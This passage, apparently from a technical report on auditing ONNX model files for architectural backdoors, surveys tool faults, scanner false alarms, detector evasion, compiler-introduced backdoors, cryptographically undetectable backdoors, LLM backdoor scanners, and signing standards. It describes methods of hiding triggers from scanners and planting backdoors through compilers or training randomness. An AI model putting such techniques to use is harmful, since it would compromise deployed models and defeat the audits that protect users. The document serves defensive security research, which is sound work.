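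Some exporters put two versions of a computation behind an If operator. Hugging Face's export tool Optimum can do this for language models. One branch reads the whole prompt, and the other reuses stored results to produce each further word. JFrog lists conditional execution paths among the ways to build an ONNX backdoor, so a scanner that looks for such paths could flag these exports. With Optimum, the calling software chooses the branch through a separate yes-or-no input. A condition that the graph calculates from the user's text would need more explanation.

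### Faults in the tools themselves

Louloudakis and Rajan found that the ONNX Optimizer often changes a model's behaviour, which an optimiser is supposed to preserve. They optimised 130 models from the official ONNX collection and ran the original and optimised versions of each on the same inputs. When the outputs differed, they optimised the original again with one pass at a time to find the pass responsible.

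The default passes crashed or produced an invalid file for 12 of the 130 models. Outputs changed in 28 of 93 image classifiers and 5 of 30 models for detecting or outlining objects. Of the seven text models, only GPT-2's output changed, and negligibly. The classifiers' changes were all below the first choice. In the worst case, a version of ResNet-50, they affected 2% of the top-five predictions and 13% of the top-ten predictions. Louloudakis and Rajan traced the problems to 15 faults, 14 of them previously unknown. *DiTOX* (Louloudakis, 2026) presented the same results under a new name at a compiler conference.

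One of the faults is in the pass that fuses BatchNormalization into Conv. In some models, such as EfficientNet-Lite4, it failed to adjust Conv's weights and instead left several arithmetic nodes that compute the BatchNormalization formula step by step. The optimised file had nodes that are not in the stated architecture, and its top-ten predictions differed by about 1% from the original's. An auditor who did not know about the fault would have reason to suspect tampering. Two other passes leave stored constants that no node uses, and an inventory of constants would also list them.

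The other main cause of changed outputs was the optimiser upgrading the file-structure version of older models without warning. This affected some of the models that use operator-set versions 7 to 9, which make up about 41% of the collection. An auditor comparing two such files should therefore note the file-structure version of each before looking for inserted logic.

Converters, which move models between frameworks, have faults of their own. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) analysed 200 reported problems in the tools that convert PyTorch and TensorFlow models to ONNX. About three-quarters of the defects were in the stage that translates individual nodes. In a third of the reported failures, the converter produced a model that ran but computed the wrong thing. These figures are shares of reported faults, so an auditor can't use them to work out how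 often a conversion goes wrong.

Compilers and runtimes can introduce errors after the auditor has checked the file. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports 56 new bugs found in two weeks of automated testing, 40 in the compiler TVM and 16 in ONNX Runtime. Developers had confirmed 42 of them and fixed 24.

*Tensor-Algebraic Property Skeletons* (2026) describes a layout error in ONNX-MLIR, a compiler for ONNX models. The operator SpaceToDepth rearranges small blocks of an image into channels. For an input whose two channels contain a, b, c, d and e, f, g, h, the ONNX specification requires the order a, e, b, f, c, g, d, h, but the compiler returned the letters in alphabetical order. Such an error leaves the ONNX file unchanged, so a diff of the file would not reveal that the deployed model gives wrong results.

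### When a conversion changes the answers

Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, measured how much models change when converters work as documented. Rane used four tools to convert four image classifiers and a sentence-sentiment classifier, then compared every decision with the original model's on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. All 34 conversions that strictly kept full precision reproduced every decision. The default settings of NVIDIA's TensorRT allow coarser rounding, which changed 9 of one classifier's 7,854 decisions.

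Conversions to eight-bit integers were much less faithful. Of the 14 main conversions for image models, only four kept accuracy within one percentage point of the original, and those four changed between 2.42% and 4.07% of the decisions. Of these four, ONNX Runtime's version of ResNet-50 changed the most decisions, on about 320 images. It corrected 102 of the original's mistakes, made 114 new ones, and replaced one wrong answer with another in the rest. Accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points, so an accuracy test would have missed nearly all of these changes.

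Some of the documented procedures severely degraded the model. TensorRT's eight-bit version of EfficientNet, which nobody had tampered with, changed 98% of the decisions and lost 84 points of accuracy.

A quantised file is also hard to reproduce. The quantiser chooses its scales by running the model on a sample of inputs, 256 of them in this study. Two versions of ResNet-50 quantised with ONNX Runtime using different samples disagreed on 3.44% of the images. An auditor who makes a quantised export as a reference without the publisher's sample should therefore expect different constants and some different answers.

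Which predictions a conversion changes is more informative than how many it changes. The conversions that kept accuracy mostly changed predictions on images where the original model gave its top two choices nearly equal probability. In a typical case, the original gave 14% to golden retriever and 12% to cocker spaniel, and the converted model reversed the order. For a small image model called DeiT, 84% of the changes made by one converter were in the tenth of images with the narrowest margins. Such a conversion would rarely overturn a confident prediction, so an auditor could reasonably look into one that did. This test doesn't work for the conversions that damaged accuracy, because they overturned confident predictions too.

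Rane recommends comparing the original and converted models' decisions on the 200 inputs where the original model's margins are narrowest, chosen before any conversion. If even one decision changes, the conversion is not exact. This rule flagged all 46 converted versions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions and none of the 35 full-precision conversions that changed no decisions. It tests conversion quality, and a dormant backdoor would pass it unless one of the 200 inputs happened to contain the trigger.

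Rane's results agree with those of Louloudakis and Rajan, who also found that optimisation did not change a model's top prediction. If a full-precision export of a classifier gives different top predictions from its source, the auditor should look for an explanation, perhaps a rounding setting or a converter fault, before accepting the export.

Models that act over many steps may be less predictable. *When Faster VLA Deployment Changes Closed-Loop Behavior* (2026) compared a robot-control model in PyTorch with its ONNX export over 300 trials in each of two groups of tasks. Success rates were nearly equal in one group (73.3% and 74.0%), but in the other the export succeeded in 33.0% of trials and the original in 56.7%. The comparison did not isolate the cause of this difference.

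### The files that PAIT-ONNX-200 flags

A commercial scanning rule, PAIT-ONNX-200, shows how hard it can be to interpret a flag. The security company Protect AI wrote the rule for its scanner, Guardian, which Palo Alto Networks now runs. In October 2024, Hugging Face began showing Guardian's results next to the files on its hub. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*, a file flagged by the rule contains an architectural backdoor. The scan results include the description "ONNX Model Contains Architectural Backdoor", but the verdict is only "Suspicious".

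Many of these files come from ML-Agents, a toolkit from the game-engine company Unity for training game characters. Beginners train an agent in a practice game and upload the result. Palo Alto Networks lists two such files, *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids* and *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget*, which come from different accounts and different games. The scanner reported both under PAIT-ONNX-200 in October 2024.

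Hugging Face's own file listings show the same pattern, although the marks there don't identify the rule. The listing for *ppo-Pyramids*, from a third account, marks the ONNX files saved at successive stages of training as suspicious and the PyTorch files saved beside them as safe. The ONNX files in *ppo-SnowballTarget* and *ML-Agents-SoccerTwos* are also marked as suspicious, as are those in *agv-demo*, which uses a custom environment instead of a standard game. The safe marks on the PyTorch files prove little, since a rule about ONNX graphs would not apply to them.

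A Hugging Face employee uploaded another of the suspicious files, which is in the company's *ML-Agents-SoccerTwos-Bad*. "Bad" probably describes how the agent plays, but this is a guess.

So many unrelated people, some of them students on a course, are unlikely to have each planted a backdoor in a practice game. A harmless feature of Unity's exporter is a better explanation, and Unity's *Changelog* (2022) documents a candidate. The exporter began writing extra tensors (arrays of numbers) into ONNX files so that a game can use the agent's most probable action instead of a random choice weighted by probability. The exporter's code, in Unity's *model serialization*, also adds outputs that give the shape of each kind of action. The resulting file has several paths from the same observations to different outputs. This can resemble an architectural backdoor, which Palo Alto Networks describes as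 typically a parallel path from input to output.

This explanation is an inference. Palo Alto Networks has not published the pattern that the rule matches, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the extra outputs trigger it. The uploaders are unrelated, but a compromised exporter could still have put the same logic into all their files. However, Unity announced its extra tensors, and nobody has shown a working trigger in any of these files. None of the companies involved appears to have said publicly whether the flags are false alarms.

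Unity's exporter can't be the whole explanation. The same rule flags a model published by NVIDIA in Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*, scanned on 27 July 2026. It also flags an image upscaler in Protect AI's *uwg / upscaler*, although the overall label there is "Safe". Neither file appears to come from ML-Agents, so the rule probably matches something that several exporters produce. The NVIDIA result also shows that the rule was still giving this verdict almost two years after the Unity files.

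Large totals of scanner warnings don't show how common such flags are. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, after scanning 4.47 million model versions. The total covers every kind of issue that the company's scanner, Guardian, reports, including code that runs when a user loads a pickle file. Protect AI does not give a separate count for architectural backdoors. It says that Guardian treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the intent, and that the company is working to reduce false positives. Childress and colleagues repeat the total as if all the issues were backdoor-like subgraphs, and name the SoccerTwos file as an example.

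### What human reviewers suspect

Human reviewers, like scanners, flag harmless parts of a model. Langford and colleagues asked 11 people from a university computer science department, mostly undergraduates and doctoral students, to review the source code of neural networks. In the first part of the study, participants saw two architectures for a minute each and chose the one they preferred. When one of the two had a backdoor, they chose the backdoored architecture a third of the time. They said they chose based on simplicity, coding style and familiarity, and hardly mentioned the backdoors.

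In the second part, Langford and colleagues told participants that the code might contain a backdoor, described what one does, and gave them two minutes per architecture. Participants found the backdoor in about 37% of reviews of backdoored networks and suspected something in 40% of reviews of clean ones. They also often pointed to a harmless component in the backdoored networks, so a reviewer's suspicion was a poor indicator of whether a network had a backdoor.

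The published counts are inconsistent. The figure of 36.66% corresponds to 11 of 30 reviews, and the results for individual networks also add up to 11, but the stated total is 10. Elsewhere the paper gives 10 of 55 cases, which would be 18%. The 55 seem to include the clean networks, where there was nothing to find. Langford and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small for statistical inference and describe the results as anecdotal.

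The participants most often mistakenly suspected a standard piece of code that downloads pretrained weights. Their second most common mistake was to suspect a function that rescales the colours of the input image using fixed numbers such as 0.229 and 0.485. The download code would not appear in an exported graph, but the rescaling would appear as a few arithmetic nodes with unexplained constants, attached directly to the raw input, where Langford and colleagues advise auditors to look for trigger detectors. An auditor of ONNX files may therefore suspect the same harmless step, perhaps with less information to judge it by, because the function's name and the surrounding code are gone.

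The study does not show how well people review graph files. Its participants worked with Python code and had very little time, while a professional auditor would have more time and better tools.

### False alarms in pickle scanning

JFrog (2025) estimated the rate of false alarms for pickle files, where the concern is code that harms the computer rather than logic inserted into the graph. It examined the models that Hugging Face had marked as unsafe because of pickle scanning and concluded that more than 96% of the warnings were false. JFrog had a commercial interest in a high number, because it sells a competing scanner and published the figure when announcing that Hugging Face had adopted that scanner.

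Many of the false alarms arose because the scanners looked for functions that malicious code often uses. One is getattr, which fetches part of a program by name. An attacker can use it to obtain a function that runs system commands, but in JFrog's harmless example, an object detector used it to fetch one of its own functions. The scanner checked only whether getattr was present, not how the code used it. A graph scanner that flags every If operator or any second path from the input would raise false alarms for the same reason.

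JFrog also counted more than 28,000 models on Hugging Face marked as suspicious, including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month, and argued that users respond by ignoring the label. It found threats that the scanners had missed, including a model marked as safe that downloaded and loaded a second, malicious model.

The 96% figure is the share of warnings that were wrong, so precision was below 4%. It is not the false-positive rate, which would also require counting the clean files that raised no warning. If tampered files are rare enough, a scanner can have very low precision even when it flags only a small share of clean files.

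### Why rare tampering makes most flags false

Suppose one file in 10,000 has been tampered with, and a scanner detects 97.49% of tampered files and flags 0.47% of clean ones. The two percentages are only illustrative and come from the test of ShadowGenes, which measured how well a scanner recognises model families. Nobody has published equivalent rates for detecting inserted logic.

Among 10,000 files, the scanner will on average flag 9,999 × 0.0047 ≈ 47 clean files and 0.97 tampered ones. The precision is 0.97/(0.97 + 47), or about 2%, so 49 of every 50 flags are false. In general, if *p* is the share of tampered files, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate,

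precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The next table keeps the two rates fixed and changes only how common tampering is.

| Tampered files per 10,000 | Tampered files flagged | Clean files flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 47 | 2% |
| 10 | 9.7 | 47 | 17% |
| 100 | 97 | 47 | 68% |

Nobody knows which row is most realistic, because there is no confirmed case of an architectural backdoor in the wild. The rate may also differ between a company that scans files from anonymous uploaders and one that scans only its own exports. A vendor's precision claim therefore means little unless the vendor also describes the mix of files it was measured on.

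Detecting more of the tampered files would barely raise precision in the first row. Even a scanner that caught all of them would have a precision of about 2%. For half of its flags to be correct, the scanner would have to flag only about one clean file in 10,000, nearly fifty times fewer than in the example.

A second check on the flagged files is more realistic. If it had the same two rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, an average of only about 0.2 of the 47 clean files would fail both checks, and precision would rise to about 81%. But two scanners that both react to If operators will flag many of the same harmless exports. The second check has to use a different kind of evidence, such as a comparison with a fresh export or an analysis of what the flagged nodes compute.

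### What published guidance says to do with a flag

For files reported under PAIT-ONNX-200, Palo Alto Networks suggests opening the model in Netron, the graph viewer, to help identify the backdoor. If that isn't possible, the company advises users to tell the creator that the model failed the scan, and says they can link to the published result. The creator should then describe the correction in the release notes. This advice is easy to follow, but it assumes there is something to correct and gives no criteria for deciding that a flag is false.

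Langford and colleagues advise inspecting the compiled graph after all optimisation, checking what happens to the raw input before the first trained layer, and keeping an allowlist of known harmless sequences. They also warn that many graphs look suspicious. If the auditor has a reference, Louloudakis and Rajan's fault-finding method can help explain an unexpected node. The auditor runs the optimiser on the reference one pass at a time to see whether an ordinary pass produces the node. If one does, the auditor still has to check that the constants and connections match.

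When JFrog's scanner flags embedded code, it extracts the code that caused the warning, puts it into a standard form, and examines how the suspicious function is used. If the use is harmless, the scanner dismisses the warning. JFrog publishes the evidence for both dismissed and confirmed warnings so that others can check the decision. It describes this procedure mainly for pickle and TensorFlow files. For an ONNX graph, the equivalent evidence would be the flagged subgraph, with its constants and its connections to the rest of the model.

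Model owners may find it hard to contest a flag. In *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, a Hugging Face forum thread, the owners of a text classifier asked where to report a warning they believed was wrong. The person who replied did not know the procedure and pointed them to general documentation on pickle files. Contacting the uploader may not settle the matter either. The people who shared the Pyramids and SnowballTarget agents probably designed none of the nodes in their files, and the maintainers of Unity's exporter are better placed to explain them.

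## How far detection holds against an informed adversary

An attacker can often test a file against a scanner first. Some scanners are free to download, and Hugging Face shows its scanners' verdicts next to uploaded files. A detector may therefore do much worse against someone who has studied it than its published accuracy suggests. There is no published detection rate for model graphs, so the best evidence comes from fields where researchers have been attacking each other's detectors for longer.

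### Detectors for similar code and malware

A tool that compares compiled functions can miss the similarity between two versions of one function, which would let a disguised copy of known malware through. It can also report a similarity between unrelated functions, which would let malicious code pass for something harmless. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fool Me If You Can*, note that false similarities are harder to provoke because the attacker has to steer the tool towards a particular wrong answer.

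*Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (2023), by its own account the first study of the question, tested three detectors: Gemini, SAFE and a graph matching network. None was robust, even though SAFE and graph matching networks had both scored well on ordinary code in the accuracy tests described earlier. The detectors held up worst when the attacker only had to break a match.

In a larger test, Uhm and colleagues altered 620 programs without changing their behavior, producing 9,565 versions, and ran six detectors on them. The simulated attacker could submit programs and see the verdicts but knew nothing about the detectors' internals. In the worst case, adding an average of about 15 instructions made a detector report a false similarity every time.

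Gemini and Genius, which use a function's control-flow graph (the possible routes through its code), handled reordered code better than BinShot, which ignores that graph. But Gemini was also one of the three detectors that failed in 2023, so resistance to one kind of change does not guarantee resistance to another. Fan and colleagues, who tested without an adversary, found performance gaps of up to 30% on more varied data. They similarly concluded that robustness to low-level differences, such as compiler settings, does not carry over to code that does the same job in a different way.

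*A Survey of Binary Code Similarity* (2019) describes the underlying trade-off between computation and robustness. Comparing the text of the code takes the least computation but is the least robust, and comparing its graph structure is in between on both. Comparing what the code does is robust against disguise but takes a great deal of computation for large pieces of code.

Research on malware classifiers shows that defenders can make evasion less successful. Keane Lucas and colleagues reported in 2023 that training a classifier on disguised malware cut one attack's success rate from 90% to 5% in the best case. Simpler ways of varying the training data did not stop the strongest attacks. The 5% figure applies to an attack the defenders already knew about, and a new attack would have to be tested separately.

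### Checkers for malicious circuits

Chip design is a closer precedent for auditing a graph. A chip design is a network of logic gates and wires, and companies often buy parts of it from outside suppliers. Childress and colleagues compare an architectural backdoor to a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit that stays inactive until a secret trigger turns it on.

Unused Circuit Identification (UCI), a checker published in 2010, flags circuitry that has no effect on the results during design tests. A 2011 paper with two of the same authors described malicious circuits that UCI did not flag. Two more checkers followed in 2013: FANCI, which flags wires that hardly ever influence a result, and VeriTrust, which flags inputs that appear redundant in normal operation. Such checkers could flag every Trojan in Trust-Hub, a standard public collection. In 2014, a team that included developers of VeriTrust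 presented DeTrust, a method that produced Trojans neither checker caught, and discussed how to extend the checkers.

A perfect score on Trust-Hub, the standard collection, therefore gave no protection against a designer who knew how the checkers worked. Its examples were not designed to evade FANCI or VeriTrust. Model auditors are in a similar position, since most of the available examples of malicious graphs predate any scanner that looks for them. The chip researchers also attacked their own tools and published the failures, which gave them specific flaws to fix.

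### Why a blocklist is never complete

A blocklist scanner reports a file if it contains a known bad pattern of operators. Langford and colleagues conclude that such a list can never be complete because the same function has too many equivalent forms. Even a harmless operator has several. Relu has at least three:

max(*x*, 0) = *x* − min(*x*, 0) = (*x* + |*x*|)/2.

Three combinations of operators can all return 0 for *x* = −3 and 3 for *x* = 3, but a signature for one would miss the other two. Langford and colleagues counted the combinations that could serve as building blocks for a trigger detector and found that the number grows exponentially with the number of operations. Banning the operators isn't practical either, because ordinary models use them everywhere.

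They recommend an allowlist because it raises an alarm at an unfamiliar form, which a blocklist would let through.

Schulz and colleagues, who built ShadowLogic, report that they disguised part of their trigger logic as ordinary model operations to evade static scanners. They did not run a scanner on the disguised model, so nobody knows how much this helped. The disguise would not help against a graph diff, because the added nodes would still have no match in a clean reference.

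### Appearance and proof

The methods covered so far differ in what a clean result depends on, and therefore in what an informed adversary has to do.

| Method | A clean result means | It can mislead if |
|---|---|---|
| Signature scan | No stored pattern matches | The logic has a form that nobody has stored |
| Learned similarity | No score passes the threshold | Small changes shift the score |
| Review by a language model | The model sees nothing suspicious | The logic looks ordinary |
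| Hash comparison | The file is identical to the reference | The reference is not clean |
| Graph diff with weights | Every node and weight has a match in the reference | The reference is not clean, or normalisation removed too much |
| Batch Isolation Checker | Different users' data stay separate | An assumption about the server or compiler is false |

Signature scans, learned similarity and language-model review all depend on what the inserted logic looks like, so an attacker who knows which patterns they detect can try to avoid them. The Batch Isolation Checker instead proves a property of the graph. The proof holds for any graph that meets its conditions, even one designed by an attacker who has read the checker's code, because the labels follow the data however the operators are arranged. Hash comparisons and exact diffs have a similar strength because they establish whether two files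 match, regardless of what an inserted change looks like.

The adversary can still attack an assumption or pursue a goal that the proof does not cover, such as a backdoor that affects only the user who triggers it. But the auditor can list and check the assumptions, whereas nobody can list all the forms of inserted logic that a signature might miss. The checker also leaves many files without a verdict. A company that relies on it against an informed adversary has to treat a missing verdict as a failed check, or the proof protects only the files that are easy to analyse.

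### Tampering that leaves the graph unchanged

A graph audit cannot find tampering outside the graph. *(A)iSpy* describes an altered model whose graph was identical to the clean one. Comparing its weights with a trusted copy would expose the change. But the paper also describes a compromised runtime that changed a model's answers without altering the file. Every check on the file would pass, so the runtime needs its own audit.

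If there is no trusted copy, the auditor needs a way to examine the weights themselves. In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models whose weights are public. It relies on three observations about models that learned a backdoor from poisoned training data:

- The trigger captures the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of a text influence the next word. The model largely ignores the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.
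- The model tends to memorise the poisoned examples, and suitable prompts can make it repeat fragments of them, including the trigger.
- Parts of the trigger often work too. If the trigger is "DEPLOYMENT", the first few letters may be enough.

The scanner first extracts memorised text from the model. It then picks out strings that could be triggers, scores them against these signs and returns a ranked list. It needs no retraining or prior knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with backdoors that its researchers had planted. In its announcement, Microsoft calls the false-positive rate low but gives no figure.

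The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on a harder task, in which the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner rebuilt a working trigger for most of the six models. The paper also notes that the method has no formal guarantee and may miss a trigger if an attacker has trained the model to respond only to the exact phrase. Microsoft says that the scanner can also miss triggers that mark a model's origin, that it has not tried the method on models that handle images, and that nobody should rely on the scanner alone.

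An outside experiment raises doubts about the memorisation step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts, without a prompt, from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one had anything to do with the backdoor. The experiment tested the idea, not the full scanner, which may recover more because it prompts the model with special markers from its chat format. The problem is more basic for inserted logic, because nobody trained the model on the trigger and so there are no poisoned examples to memorise.

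An auditor may not need to reconstruct the trigger to detect a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work in which simple classifiers used a model's internal values to detect that a backdoor was about to act, with an AUC above 0.99. Researchers had built the models as controlled examples, and the method works only while the model is running.

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent read-only access to the weights of models that process images and text. The agent could not run the models or see a clean copy. It looked for unusual weights concentrated in a few places, and flagged every model with a planted backdoor and no clean ones. The experiment covered only five base models, and the main text reports no test against an attacker who knew how the auditor worked. The agent judges weights by their appearance,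 so the record of code-similarity detectors is a reason to run such a test before relying on it.

### Logic that enters at compilation

Many companies compile a model for particular hardware after they have approved the file. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor at this point. The backdoor worked on every triggered input and had no effect on clean ones. The paper concludes that an auditor can reliably detect such logic only at the stage where it is inserted.

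Running the finished program on test inputs is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Clifford and colleagues put the difficulty of guessing their image trigger at 300 bits, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possibilities, too many for any search to cover a meaningful share. They call for provenance, a verifiable record of where the data, architecture, compiler and hardware came from. Childress and colleagues warn that no analysis of the software would detect a malicious circuit in an AI chip.

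The compiler need not be malicious. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studied official, unmodified compilers and distinguished three standards a compiled model might meet. Let *M*(*x*) be the original model's scores for an input *x*, and *C*(*x*) the compiled model's scores.

1. Semantic equivalence: *M*(*x*) = *C*(*x*) for every possible input.
2. Decision equivalence: *M* and *C* give the highest score to the same answer for every possible input.
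3. Observable decision equivalence: they agree on the answer for every input in a test sample.

Compilers reorder calculations to save time, which can slightly change the result because computers round after each step. Chen and colleagues tried three compilers on three models, on ordinary processors and graphics chips, with 100 inputs each time. The scores always differed, typically by less than a millionth, but the chosen answers always agreed. The compilers therefore met the third standard and failed the first. Nobody can test the second directly, because there are too many possible inputs.

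Chen and colleagues showed that the gap between the second and third standards matters. They produced models that passed four backdoor detectors but became backdoored when an unmodified compiler processed them. Across their main tests, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time after compilation, and on ordinary inputs the compiled model's predictions almost always matched the original's.

A sample of ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence that compilation has preserved a model's behaviour. Testing the compiled version is better, but the auditor has to use the same compiler and hardware as the deployment. In one experiment, a trigger aimed at one combination of compiler and hardware worked 99.8% of the time on that combination and only at chance level on the other five. Schulz and colleagues recommend developing formal tools to certify that a graph computes the same function before and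 after export. Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest that a tool that also covers compilation would have to allow for rounding and prove that the differences it allows cannot change an answer.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found what they call natural triggers in 31. The team searched for inputs on which a model's two highest scores were almost equal, where a tiny rounding difference can change the answer, so these triggers are not evidence of tampering. Rane's converted models had the same weakness.

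### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings no detector can find every backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. An honest company returns a classifier *h*, while a dishonest one returns *h̃* and keeps a secret key. With the key, the dishonest company can change any application *x* very slightly into *x*′ so that *h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*), where +1 means approval and −1 means rejection. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *h̃* from *h* with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

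One way of inserting a backdoor works on any classifier, but the backdoor is hidden only from a bank that is limited to submitting loan applications and seeing the answers. The method uses a digital signature scheme and assumes that nobody can forge the signatures. Without the signing key, the bank cannot feasibly find even one application on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. An auditor who reads the graph has a better chance of detecting the backdoor, because the signature check is extra computation that an honest classifier would not need.

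Another result holds even if the bank has the architecture, the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. This leaves the graph unchanged, so a graph audit cannot reveal the tampering. The proof covers two simple types of network. For one, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For the other, it assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group of nodes, all connected to one another, in a large random graph.

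*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this second result applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, a description that does not fit large pretrained models. A later proof covers arbitrary networks, including language models, but needs indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic tool that is still impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues study a stronger, statistical form of undetectability, which does not depend on limits to the detector's computing power.

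*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a result in the defender's favour for cases where an attacker can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind could learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's model cannot learn it either. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof.

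Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and the defender still has to obtain the examples. It excludes attackers who control the training algorithm's random numbers or write to the model directly, so it does not cover Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors or logic inserted into a graph.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect inserted logic may still be able to neutralise it, and the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors considered several ways to do this. The bank could require a proof that the company had trained the model correctly, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training. Further training might not help, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work only if the bank knows how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker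 who knows about the noise can prepare for it.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, gave a stronger defense for some tasks, which removes inserted logic without having to find it. They compare this to washing germs off one's hands. The idea comes from a method developed in the 1980s to correct faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find 30 + 50, a user picks a random number, say 17, and asks the program for 30 + 17 = 47 and 50 − 17 = 33, then for 47 + 33 = 80. All three answers are right about 0.85³ = 61% of the time. That is more than half, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. Planting a wrong answer for 30 + 50 would achieve nothing, because the user almost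 never enters that sum.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar procedures can neutralise backdoors in machine-learning models. One version produces a complete clean model, and a more efficient one produces a safe answer for a single input. Both only need to query the suspect model, so they apply whether the backdoor is in the weights or the graph.

The proofs depend on the task rather than the model because they require the correct answers to be close to a simple mathematical rule, such as a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, or one that depends on only a few of them. In the addition example, the user can replace one question with several random ones because the rules of arithmetic connect their answers. Nobody has shown that the correct labels for photographs of cats and dogs follow such a rule, so the method offers no guarantee for the five-node classifier. Goldwasser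 and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

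## What a defensible audit standard would require

Buyers, regulators and courts that rely on someone else's audit need to know which file the auditor examined, what the auditor looked for and how often the method is wrong. No published standard seems to cover all of this for model graph files. Several schemes can identify a file's supplier or show that the file has changed. Two older fields, computer forensics and anti-malware testing, have rules for making a tool's results defensible.

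### Signing a model

The publisher digitally signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who replaces both the file and its published hash still can't produce the publisher's signature for the new hash.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common model-signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signing tool hashes every file that belongs to the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so the signature also covers an ONNX model's separate weights file. The signature is stored in its own file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. OMS works with any model format, which is useful because ONNX has no built-in integrity check for changes to the graph, as Schulz and colleagues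 point out.

The user checking a signature also has to decide whose signature to accept. Sigstore, one of the signing systems that OMS supports, can tie a signature to an online account, so the publisher doesn't have to look after a long-lived key. In an example from Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user checking a model specifies both the expected identity and the service that confirms it. If the user accepted any valid signature, an attacker could replace the model and sign the replacement from another account.

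OpenSSF recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature each time someone uploads the model to a hub, selects it for deployment or uses it to build another model. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle have adopted the signing format. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes another framework, adapted from one for photographs and video, that can reveal tampering with models.

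### Build records and bills of materials

A signature doesn't describe how the publisher made the file. Google (2023) proposed filling this gap with SLSA, a framework for recording how software was built. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a request to the signing project, the developer ralphbean distinguishes three kinds of record. An OMS signature helps verify integrity and authenticity, SLSA provenance describes how the model was built, and a bill of materials lists the model's components, training datasets, foundation models and software dependencies. The two main formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both describe machine-learning models.

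A build record that named the exporter and its version would save an auditor a lot of work. For instance, it could show at once that a hundred flagged files from unrelated accounts all came from the same Unity exporter. The auditor would still have to find out what the exporter had put in the files.

OpenSSF is working with the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, to add information to signatures, including details of training data, hardware and evidence of compliance. The coalition's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes the aim as tamper-proof metadata records. Such a record can still be wrong if its author made a mistake or lied.

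### Official guidance and law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. It lists data poisoning and model poisoning among the attacks that developers should guard against where appropriate. The article specifies the result developers must achieve but gives no procedure for examining a file.

Guidance from ETSI, a European standards body, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also general. ETSI's baseline requirements for AI security cover supply chains and testing, and NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks on machine learning and defences against them. Neither seems to set a test for inserted logic. A company could cite any of these texts as a reason to commission a graph audit, but the auditor would have to find a method elsewhere.

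### What the ONNX project covers

In its *Security Assurance Case*, the ONNX project (2026) promises that a malicious file should not corrupt the memory of the program that reads it or make that program open files outside the model's directory. The threat model doesn't include what the graph computes. The project signs its own software releases with Sigstore, but this doesn't authenticate models that other people make with the software.

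ONNX also provides a checker for model files, but it doesn't run automatically when a file is loaded. The project describes the checker as best-effort and warns that a file can pass even if some of its nodes break the specification, so an auditor shouldn't treat a pass as evidence that the graph is clean. ONNX's reference implementation can run a model, but the project doesn't yet consider it safe for production use on untrusted inputs. An auditor who uses it on a suspect file should run it in isolation.

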